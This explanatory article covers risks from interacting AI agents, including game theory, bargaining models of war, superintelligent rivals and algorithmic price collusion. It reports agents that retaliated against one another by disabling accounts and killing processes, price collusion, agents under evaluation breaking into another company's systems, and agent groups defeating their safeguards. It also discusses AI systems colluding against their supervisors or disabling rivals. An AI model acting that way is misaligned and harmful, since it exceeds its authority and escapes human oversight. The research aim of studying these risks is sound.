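# Interacting Advanced AI Systems: Competition, Autonomous Weapons and Arms Races

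## What are the risks of interacting AI systems, and how do they differ from the risks of one system?

Companies, governments and individuals use AI systems that act on their behalf, and these systems increasingly interact in markets, in shared software, on social media and in military planning. The study of what can go wrong when they interact is a branch of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, although most research in that field has been on one system at a time. Research on interacting systems draws heavily on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on the study of war and trade, because rival firms and states faced many of the same problems long before computers existed.

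### Agents, principals and control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little human input. For example, a system that compares flights, pays for one and rebooks after a cancellation is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not. An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. The system is aligned if it tries to do what its principal intends. An aligned agent can still make mistakes, and it can do a great deal of damage if its principal is malicious.

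The control problem is how to ensure that humans can direct, correct and stop very capable AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), similarly says that people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer count on being able to steer it, keep it within limits or shut it down. The UN General Assembly created the panel, which consists of 40 experts. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions for such a loss: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A single system can meet all three.

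The control problem would be hardest for a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, and writers disagree about how many there would be. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one power equipped with AI, dominates. In a multipolar world, several such systems or powers have comparable strength, and the powers might go to war with each other even if each kept its own AI under perfect control.

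In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both a world with one dominant AI system and a world with many, but devoted most of the book to controlling a single dominant system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger sorted problems by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. They argued that a solution for one person with one system would leave much of the danger in place when many people each have their own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, Hammond, Chan and colleagues catalogued what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, with examples from experiments and existing markets.

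By 2026, AI systems were already interacting with one another in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists coding tools in which one agent hands work to others, as well as financial trading agents and social media bots that serve users with different interests. It also reports that developers do not currently train agents built on language models for strategic dealings with competitors. When a company's agent misbehaves alone, the company can find and fix the fault, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) points out that failures that emerge between the agents of several organisations may lie beyond any one organisation's controls.

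### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

In game theory, a "game" consists of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. In the most famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose between restraint and defection without first seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

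| | B shows restraint | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by holding back.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, even though another outcome would be better for everyone. This makes it Pareto-inefficient, which means that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Smarter players would still defect, because the reasoning that leads to 1, 1 contains no mistake.

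The trap also arises with more than two players. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Each agent could improve its chances of getting a slot by asking more often. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon flooded the system with small programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which 117 succeeded.

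Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, and each shows restraint until the other defects, then defects forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is ½ or more, so players who care enough about the future can sustain it without outside enforcement. Arms agreements and price cartels can both rest on this logic. Repetition does not guarantee restraint, however. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

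The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is a concept in international relations closely related to the prisoner's dilemma. One side's defensive steps make the other less safe, so both arm. For example, a state that fears attack buys missiles. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the missiles are for and buys some too, which leaves both states poorer and no safer.

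Two states that both want peace can still arm against each other solely because each doubts that the other will hold back. If the 5 in the table becomes a 2, each side likes mutual restraint best and gains nothing by exploiting a peaceful neighbour. There are then two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Believable reassurance could be enough to prevent arming here, whereas in the original table somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties.

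Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Software that looks for security flaws is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same search can help someone repair a system or break into it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between the agents is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate despite sharing goals, and conflict occurs when they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance among sellers who should be competing, or between an AI system and another that is supposed to check it.

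The classification leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system, including the alignment problem. It therefore excludes a chatbot inventing a court ruling, but includes a small error that grows as one system after another rewrites the same text. It also covers almost none of the benefits of having many agents, such as greater robustness and a wider spread of power, so it can't be used to weigh those benefits against the risks.

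Hammond and colleagues define conflict much more broadly than the everyday word. Their definition covers every Pareto-inefficient outcome among agents whose interests partly overlap, including wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. They cite other researchers' simulation of shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution, in which even the most advanced of 15 language models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. They also count escalation in simulated military crises as conflict. Oddly, the definition excludes outright exploitation of one side by the other, which the victim would surely call conflict. In the table above, for example, the outcome 5, 0 is not inefficient, because any change would leave A worse off.

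Miscoordination is the easiest of the three to demonstrate cleanly, because nobody has a motive to fail. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it in a traffic experiment. Drivers in the United States pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the experimenters assumed that drivers in India pull over to the left. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American rule and another on the Indian rule, using examples that a stronger model wrote and people reviewed. A third model described pictures of road scenes in words, and the two fine-tuned models then chose what to do.

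Untuned copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 runs, while the tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. That difference is far too large to be chance. The tuned models shared a goal, and each followed a sound rule that would have worked well among drivers trained the same way. This was an early demonstration on models that were already old when it appeared, and the experimenters deliberately gave them conflicting conventions. It shows that incompatible conventions can make agents with a common goal fail, but not how often conventions conflict on real roads or elsewhere.

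Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, because more capable agents may pursue their separate interests more effectively. An Anthropic experiment partly tests the prediction about miscoordination. Swarms of up to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, with a shared forum and a shared code store. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, few of which made it into the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 managed both to share files and to merge its work. Coordination improved with the newer models, but the games were bad in every case.

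*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studies rule enforcement in a simulated society of AI agents, matches other experiments in the series to the remaining headings of the classification. In the conflict experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies took each other for saboteurs and retaliated by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. No agent's instructions called for this. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, though some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or did not end. In the collusion experiment, agents in a pricing game matched each other's prices to the penny even after the researchers had removed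 every private channel between them.

### Seven risk factors

The three failure modes describe what goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, mechanisms that can cause a failure more or less regardless of the agents' goals.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A buyer cannot check a seller's word about a used car, so a sound car stays unsold |
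| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group | After eight rewrites of news articles by a language model, correct answers to factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour undesirable traits | Over simulated generations that inherited successful strategies, GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less |
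| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that react to one another fall into feedback loops | Two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both asked $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises on which others can rely | Two traders would both gain from a deal, but neither dares to deliver first |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Several models with working safeguards together complete a task that the safeguards should have blocked |
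| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes for attack | One doctored image spread from agent to agent and defeated the safeguards of a network of up to a million |

The factors overlap and tend to follow from one another. Private information may start a dispute, feedback may escalate it, and lack of trust may prevent a settlement.

Anthropic found that information asymmetry can lead a group of AI agents to the wrong decision even when they can communicate freely. Researchers divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong answer, while the facts that each knew privately pointed to the right one. The agents could talk freely before they voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models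 in between 17% and 36%. The agents either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once a majority had formed, much as human committees do.

Similarity between agents is another risk, although it can also help them coordinate. The untuned models in the traffic experiment rarely collided over conventions, presumably because both had the same habits. But agents with the same habits also make the same mistakes together. In one early run of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their separate branches of the code. This was harmless in a game, but such a coincidence would be more dangerous if the agents were all placing the same bet.

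Of these factors, emergent agency differs most from single-system risks, because inspecting each agent can miss the problem. The Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* states that combining safe agents does not guarantee that the group will be safe. In one study, Anthropic built two small artificial organisations, a consultancy and a software team, from agents with different roles. The groups found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's.

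Some specialists are less inclined to treat the risks of interacting systems as a separate subject. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists over several rounds, called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. The expert thought that proper controls on each deployed system could deal with, for example, coordinated cyberattacks. Both positions allow that interaction matters, since a catalyst can turn tolerable faults into intolerable ones. They disagree over whether controls on individual systems would be enough, which probably depends on the risk factor. Better security for each agent should slow the spread of an infectious image, but it would not help two traders who cannot trust each other.

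### Evidence from systems in use

Almost all the evidence so far on the risks of interacting AI systems comes from experiments. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February that evidence from systems in actual use "remains limited". They list miscoordination and conflict among the documented reliability problems, and warn that errors can pass from agent to agent and that agents running on the same underlying model may fail together. They expect these risks to grow as interacting systems become more common.

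Part of that judgement was soon out of date, because unwanted cooperation among AI agents has now occurred outside staged experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the breach as evidence about a real system, outside the laboratory. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson interprets the breach and two other recent cases as confirming the warnings of 2025, since groups of agents coordinated in ways that nobody had authorised, or did harm through small steps that each looked innocent. Anderson works for the foundation that published those warnings, so he is not a neutral judge, and he concedes that the agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving on their own.

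The incidents are much weaker evidence about conflict between agents that serve rival companies or states, since the agents in the OpenAI case all belonged to one developer. The record is thin partly because few people have looked. Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in the long safety documents that companies publish with their new models.

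## Would there be one superintelligent system or several, and would several fight?

Superintelligent systems could fight each other only if more than one existed. That depends largely on whether the first one could stop its rivals from catching up, and whether it would choose to.

### The argument for a single winner

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to the early 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that a self-improving AI system might race ahead within days or even hours. In 2005 Bostrom wrote about a "singleton", which could take the form of a permanent world government that AI makes feasible.

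The argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach when nobody powerful stands in the way. A system that could disable its rivals would therefore have a reason to do so, whatever else it wanted, and the best time would be before they could defend themselves. A government in command of such a system might reason the same way. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness, urges the United States to reach superintelligence first. A central claim of the essay is that the leader will have "a decisive military advantage".

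The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that capability doubles at regular intervals and that a rival is four months behind. If a doubling takes two years, the leader is about 12% more capable than the rival. If it takes a month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it takes a week, more than 100,000 times.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the other parts of the argument into a simple model with three lengths of time: the lag between the first system and the second, the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system wins outright if

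attack time < lag + defence time.

With a lag of about 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18, well before the attack, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. In another example, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, ends up at least 92% confident of a single winner, though that figure is only as reliable as the guesses it is based on.

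The time a system takes to become powerful cancels out of the inequality because the model gives both systems the same growth period. Growth speed still matters indirectly, since a system that has grown further by the time it acts will probably need less time to prepare an attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose whether to attack. If a failed attack would do it little harm, the first system should attack even at poor odds. The risk of retaliation or lost trade would make it more cautious, and so would doubt about whether it really is the first. Having more rivals also discourages an attack. If the contests are independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of beating each rival has a 59% chance of beating all of them if there are five, and a 35% chance if there are ten.

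The cost of defence matters too. In computer security, attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. A defender who invests enough to find nearly all of them is much safer. Defenders also need time to deliver repairs to users, and this counts as part of their preparation time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each. It did so by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The experimenters could not repeat this with the Chrome browser.

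Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes the case against a single winner, though he disputes it. The case is that sudden jumps in technology are rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, rivals will buy or steal what the leader has, and coalitions will form against any frontrunner. Theft is a particular worry for a leader in AI because a thief who copies a model gets all of it at once, which cuts the leader's head start to almost nothing. But a leader can also sell the use of its systems while keeping the methods behind them secret, and spend the income on getting further ahead.

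The first developer of superintelligence might also have the ability to stop its rivals and not use it. Pimpale compares this developer with the leading power of the early Cold War. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

### How close the leaders were in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Claude Fable 5.2 is a little over four months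 ahead of GPT-6 Astra and about seven months ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

Those conversions are rough. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) equated an eight-point gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models with about four months, presumably because the frontier had been moving faster than its average pace.

Anthropic was alone at the top for only about a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as the top two on Epoch's index. On a separate index, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

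The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Computing power is spread much less evenly than model scores. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory that matched the best American model, or stole it, might still run far fewer copies.

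So no developer had anything like a decisive strategic advantage in public view, but this doesn't show that none can get one. A four-month lead is short in an industry but very long compared with an attack that takes days, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality it would be enough for a single winner. It would also matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which would fit such a speed-up, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Public indices also rank models on tests of general ability, which are a poor measure of a system's ability to disable a rival, and they leave out systems that a developer keeps to itself.

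### Why rational rivals should not need to fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the standard starting point for asking whether several superintelligent systems would go to war if they survived side by side. Fearon wrote about states, but his model needs only two sides that know what they want and can hurt each other. War harms both sides, so both would do better if they agreed beforehand on what the war would have settled. Fearon asked what could stop rational leaders from making such an agreement.

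Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory or control over computing power. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War also causes losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, measured in the same units. On average, war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B.

Suppose they could instead divide the prize peacefully, with a share *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. A prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which means *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever that cost is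 above zero.

For example, suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war reduces A's payoff by 0.10 and B's by 0.15. War is then worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, so both do better with any deal that gives A a share between 0.50 and 0.75. At a share of 0.60, A gains 0.10 compared with fighting and B gains 0.15.

This rules out some popular explanations of war. Both sides here expect to gain more from fighting than they lose, yet both would still be better off with a deal, so expecting a net gain is not enough to explain war. The lack of a world government to stop them is not enough either. Fearon's model does assume that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. A dislike of risk would only widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

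### Why bargains fail

Fearon argues that rational sides might still fight because of private information or commitment problems. He finds a third explanation, that the stakes can't be divided, less convincing.

Private information can make the range hard to find. In the example, suppose B has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, while A still believes its own chance is 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.50 of the prize and B no less than 0.55, which add up to more than the whole prize.

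B could tell A about the weapon, but A would have little reason to believe it, because B would make the same claim if it had no weapon. Proving that the weapon exists might also make it useless. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

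A side may even risk war knowingly. Say A thinks B's losses from war are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.85, which B will accept only if its losses would be 0.25. The higher demand brings A 0.85 half the time and a war worth 0.50 the other half. That averages 0.675, which is more than the safe 0.65, so a rational A accepts an even chance of war. Talking first doesn't help, because B would claim that its losses would be small whether or not that is true. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind such announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

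Even when both sides know everything, war can result from a commitment problem, the inability to make a promise that the other side can rely on once circumstances change. An advantage in striking first can create this problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked by surprise, but only 0.45 if B attacked first. With the same costs as before, A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only for a share of at least 0.40. Together, these shares again exceed the whole prize. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one side would gain by breaking any deal they made. Repeated dealings can sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't help here if the victim of a surprise attack does not survive it.

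Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often destroy the bargaining range completely. Even in 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that this left no room for a bargain. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range and make every other problem harder to solve.

### When power is shifting

The case most relevant to AI is a shift in power, because AI could make one side much stronger in a short time. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will soon fall to 0.3 as B builds better AI. The present accounts for 0.2 of the total value at stake and the future for 0.8. The costs of war are unchanged.

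If A attacks now, it gets 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50. If it waits, B can offer it at most everything available today, which is worth 0.2. Later, fighting would get A only 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.20, and because the rising side makes the offers in Fearon's model, B will offer A only that much. Peace therefore gives A at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.36, which is less than 0.50, so A attacks.

Both sides would have done better with any steady share for A between 0.50 and 0.75. If B gave A everything today, a later share of 0.375 would be enough to prevent the attack. B would gladly promise that share, but once B is strong, nothing will make it give A more than 0.20, and A knows this.

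Neither side in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. A only needs to fear the peace it will have to accept later, not a future attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing power, although Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

The pace of the shift matters as much as its size. If today counted for half the total instead of a fifth, B could concede enough to prevent war, because peace would then be worth up to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 to A. With the original weights, a small decline would not lead to war either, because A attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below 0.475. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. Very fast AI progress would produce such shifts, and a state that expected to fall behind might sabotage a rival's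 AI projects rather than start a war.

The rising side can sometimes remove the danger by giving away part of its new strength. This is why European powers that gained territory used to allow their rivals compensating gains. A leader in AI might share chips or models, but this works only if the transfer is hard to reverse.

The third possible explanation for fighting is that the stakes cannot be divided. In 1870 France and Prussia quarrelled over who should take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon finds this explanation weak because the sides can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done with construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that some bargain better than war exists even when the prize cannot be split. The problem is then again one of commitment, because the loser of a lottery may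 refuse to accept the result. Control over a world with superintelligence might pose the same problem if only one power could hold it.

### Would superintelligent systems bargain better?

Superintelligent systems would probably make fewer mistakes. Human analysts can look at the same armies and reach different conclusions because war is so complex, and better reasoning should reduce such disagreements. But the players in Fearon's model already reason perfectly. They fight because they have reasons to bluff and cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Greater intelligence alone does not remove either problem, so AI systems would need some ability that human leaders lack to overcome them.

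One candidate is the ability to read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

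In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tennenholtz's program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, and cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. However, a single different character is enough to make CliqueBot defect.

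DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one, so no program can exploit it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) contains a proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the search is long enough, although the reasoning looks circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It is easy to prove that if a proof of cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, and under the theorem's conditions this is enough to prove that they cooperate.

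Other programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. In one design that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers, a program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's response and copies it. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and each earlier simulation copies that cooperation. Against such a program, constant defection earns an average of 5*ε* + (1 − *ε*), or 1 + 4*ε*, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as *ε* is below one half.

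Readable code could give the side that is gaining power a way to make a believable promise, which it lacked before. B could show A a program that will leave A a share of 0.375 however strong B becomes. A could check the program and call off the attack. Private information might also matter less, since a system that lets others read its code has fewer secrets about what it would accept.

The two systems could also merge by building a joint successor with a goal that combines both of theirs, say with a weight of 0.6 on A's and 0.4 on B's, and handing over everything to it. The agreement would then not depend on either system keeping a promise after power had shifted, because the two would no longer be separate parties. Besides avoiding the damage of war, a merger can give both sides more than an equal split of resources would. Suppose A values one resource at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and B has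 the opposite preferences. Splitting each resource equally gives both sides 0.5, while a successor that weighs the two goals equally would devote the first resource to A's goal and the second to B's, giving each side 0.8.

### Why better commitments may not bring peace

One of several replies to this optimism is that readable code supports far too many bargains. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates a general theorem that any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum it can guarantee itself is possible in a program equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these outcomes include 3 each, a deal in which B always cooperates while A defects a quarter of the time, which gives A 3.5 and B 2.25, and the mirror image of that deal. If each side's designers choose a program that accepts only the deal favouring their own side, the programs reach no agreement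 and both defect.

Two sides that sincerely want to be fair can still disagree about what is fair. In the war example, one could argue that A should get 0.60, which matches its chance of winning, or 0.625, which divides the savings from peace equally. Suppose A's program refuses anything below 0.625 and B's refuses to give more than 0.60. They go to war and destroy 0.25 because of a disagreement over 0.025. Designers could avoid this by making their programs accept a little less when the other side's idea of fairness differs, but the other side could then pretend to disagree in order to get a better deal.

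Being able to commit also gives each side a reason to commit first. If A irrevocably demands 0.70 before B acts, B's best response is to accept 0.30, since war would give it 0.25. B has the same incentive to commit first, which would leave A with 0.55. Suppose they split the savings equally if neither commits. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in its demand |
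|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| **A locks in its demand** | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.25 |

Each side wants to lock in if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other locks in. If they must choose at the same moment without coordinating, the symmetrical equilibrium is for each to lock in with probability 0.6. There is then a 36% chance that both lock in and go to war, even though each knows everything about the other. Superintelligent systems might recognise this danger and agree to avoid it. They might also rush to commit before thinking carefully, because a system that stops to think may find that the other has already locked in.

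Threats become more believable for the same reason as promises. Human leaders often threaten wars that they would never start, and their opponents know it. A system doesn't have this problem if it can show code that will carry out a threat whatever the consequences. It could use this ability for extortion as well as deterrence. The theorem about program equilibria covers both generous bargains and those that leave one side barely above its minimum.

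Inspection may also be unreliable. The results in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* assume that each side can fully see the other's true procedures. In practice, a system could show one program and run another, or its owner could replace it after the inspection. Even an honest system would have a reason to refuse inspection, much as Japan did in 1904, because code that reveals its intentions probably reveals its weak points too.

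Predicting what a program will do from its code is hard even when the code is genuine. DupocBot and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, are each only a few lines long. Yet what happens when they meet was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and no one can yet work out from them what it will do in every situation.

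Partial inspection could still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability estimate of which program they face, as when one AI system can question another but cannot see inside it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. These were small games with a fixed menu of programs, which differ greatly from two powers deciding whether to disarm. The researchers also treat the cooperation as a danger, because AI systems that can read each other might collude against the people who supervise them.

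Merging has similar weak points. Each side must check that the successor has the agreed goal, and that the other side has not hidden a copy of itself, with some computers and weapons, to take over later. Software is easy to copy, so ruling out a hidden copy may be harder than verifying that a human army has disarmed. The two sides must also agree on the weights, which reopens the dispute over 0.60 and 0.625.

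On balance, superintelligent systems would have ways to avoid war that states have never had, and good reason to use them. But these methods depend on trustworthy inspection, and they would come too late if the systems committed irreversibly to incompatible demands before they could inspect each other. The danger would probably be greatest early on, when power was changing fastest and the systems could verify little about each other.

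### What would happen to humans

If the systems are aligned, they act on behalf of people, so a war between them is a war between states or companies. People would suffer as they do in other wars, perhaps from far more destructive weapons. A merger of the systems would amount to a treaty between human groups, with each group's goals weighted by what it could have won by force. Groups without a powerful system of their own might get very little.

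If the systems are not aligned, humans may have no say in what happens between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict that no AI system wins. This could happen even if none of the systems were hostile to humans, because power stations, factories and computer networks would be obvious targets, and human life depends on all of them.

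Peace between such systems may not be better for people. In Fearon's model, each side's share depends on what it could win or destroy in a war. Suppose humans had a 2% chance of defeating a group of AI systems, and the systems' losses from fighting would equal 3% of what was at stake. The systems would accept no less than 95%, leaving humans at most 5%. Humans might get nothing if their own losses from fighting would exceed the value of their 2% chance. A merger that left out human interests would be worse still, since humans could no longer play one system off against another.

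Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless tentatively conclude that several systems would be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system won, there would be a 90% chance that it was misaligned. If there were many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and even a weak humanity might be a useful coalition partner, as small states sometimes are. With ten systems whose chances were independent, the probability that at least one was aligned would be about 65%.

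Independence is a strong assumption because similar systems may share the same flaw, in which case ten would be no safer than one. A lone ally would also have to be strong enough to affect the outcome of a war or of bargaining over a merger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their conclusion could reverse if conflict between the systems were likely to last.

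## What happens to markets and institutions when AI systems compete in them?

Competing AI systems can do damage without being superintelligent or hostile. Companies already let software set many prices and make many trades, and each program can do its job well while the market as a whole works worse. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among the recent adopters of pricing tools based on generative AI.

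### Price collusion without an agreement

A seller who charges far more than a product costs to make normally loses customers to rivals. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, but competition law usually forbids such agreements. It does much less to restrict tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without communicating.

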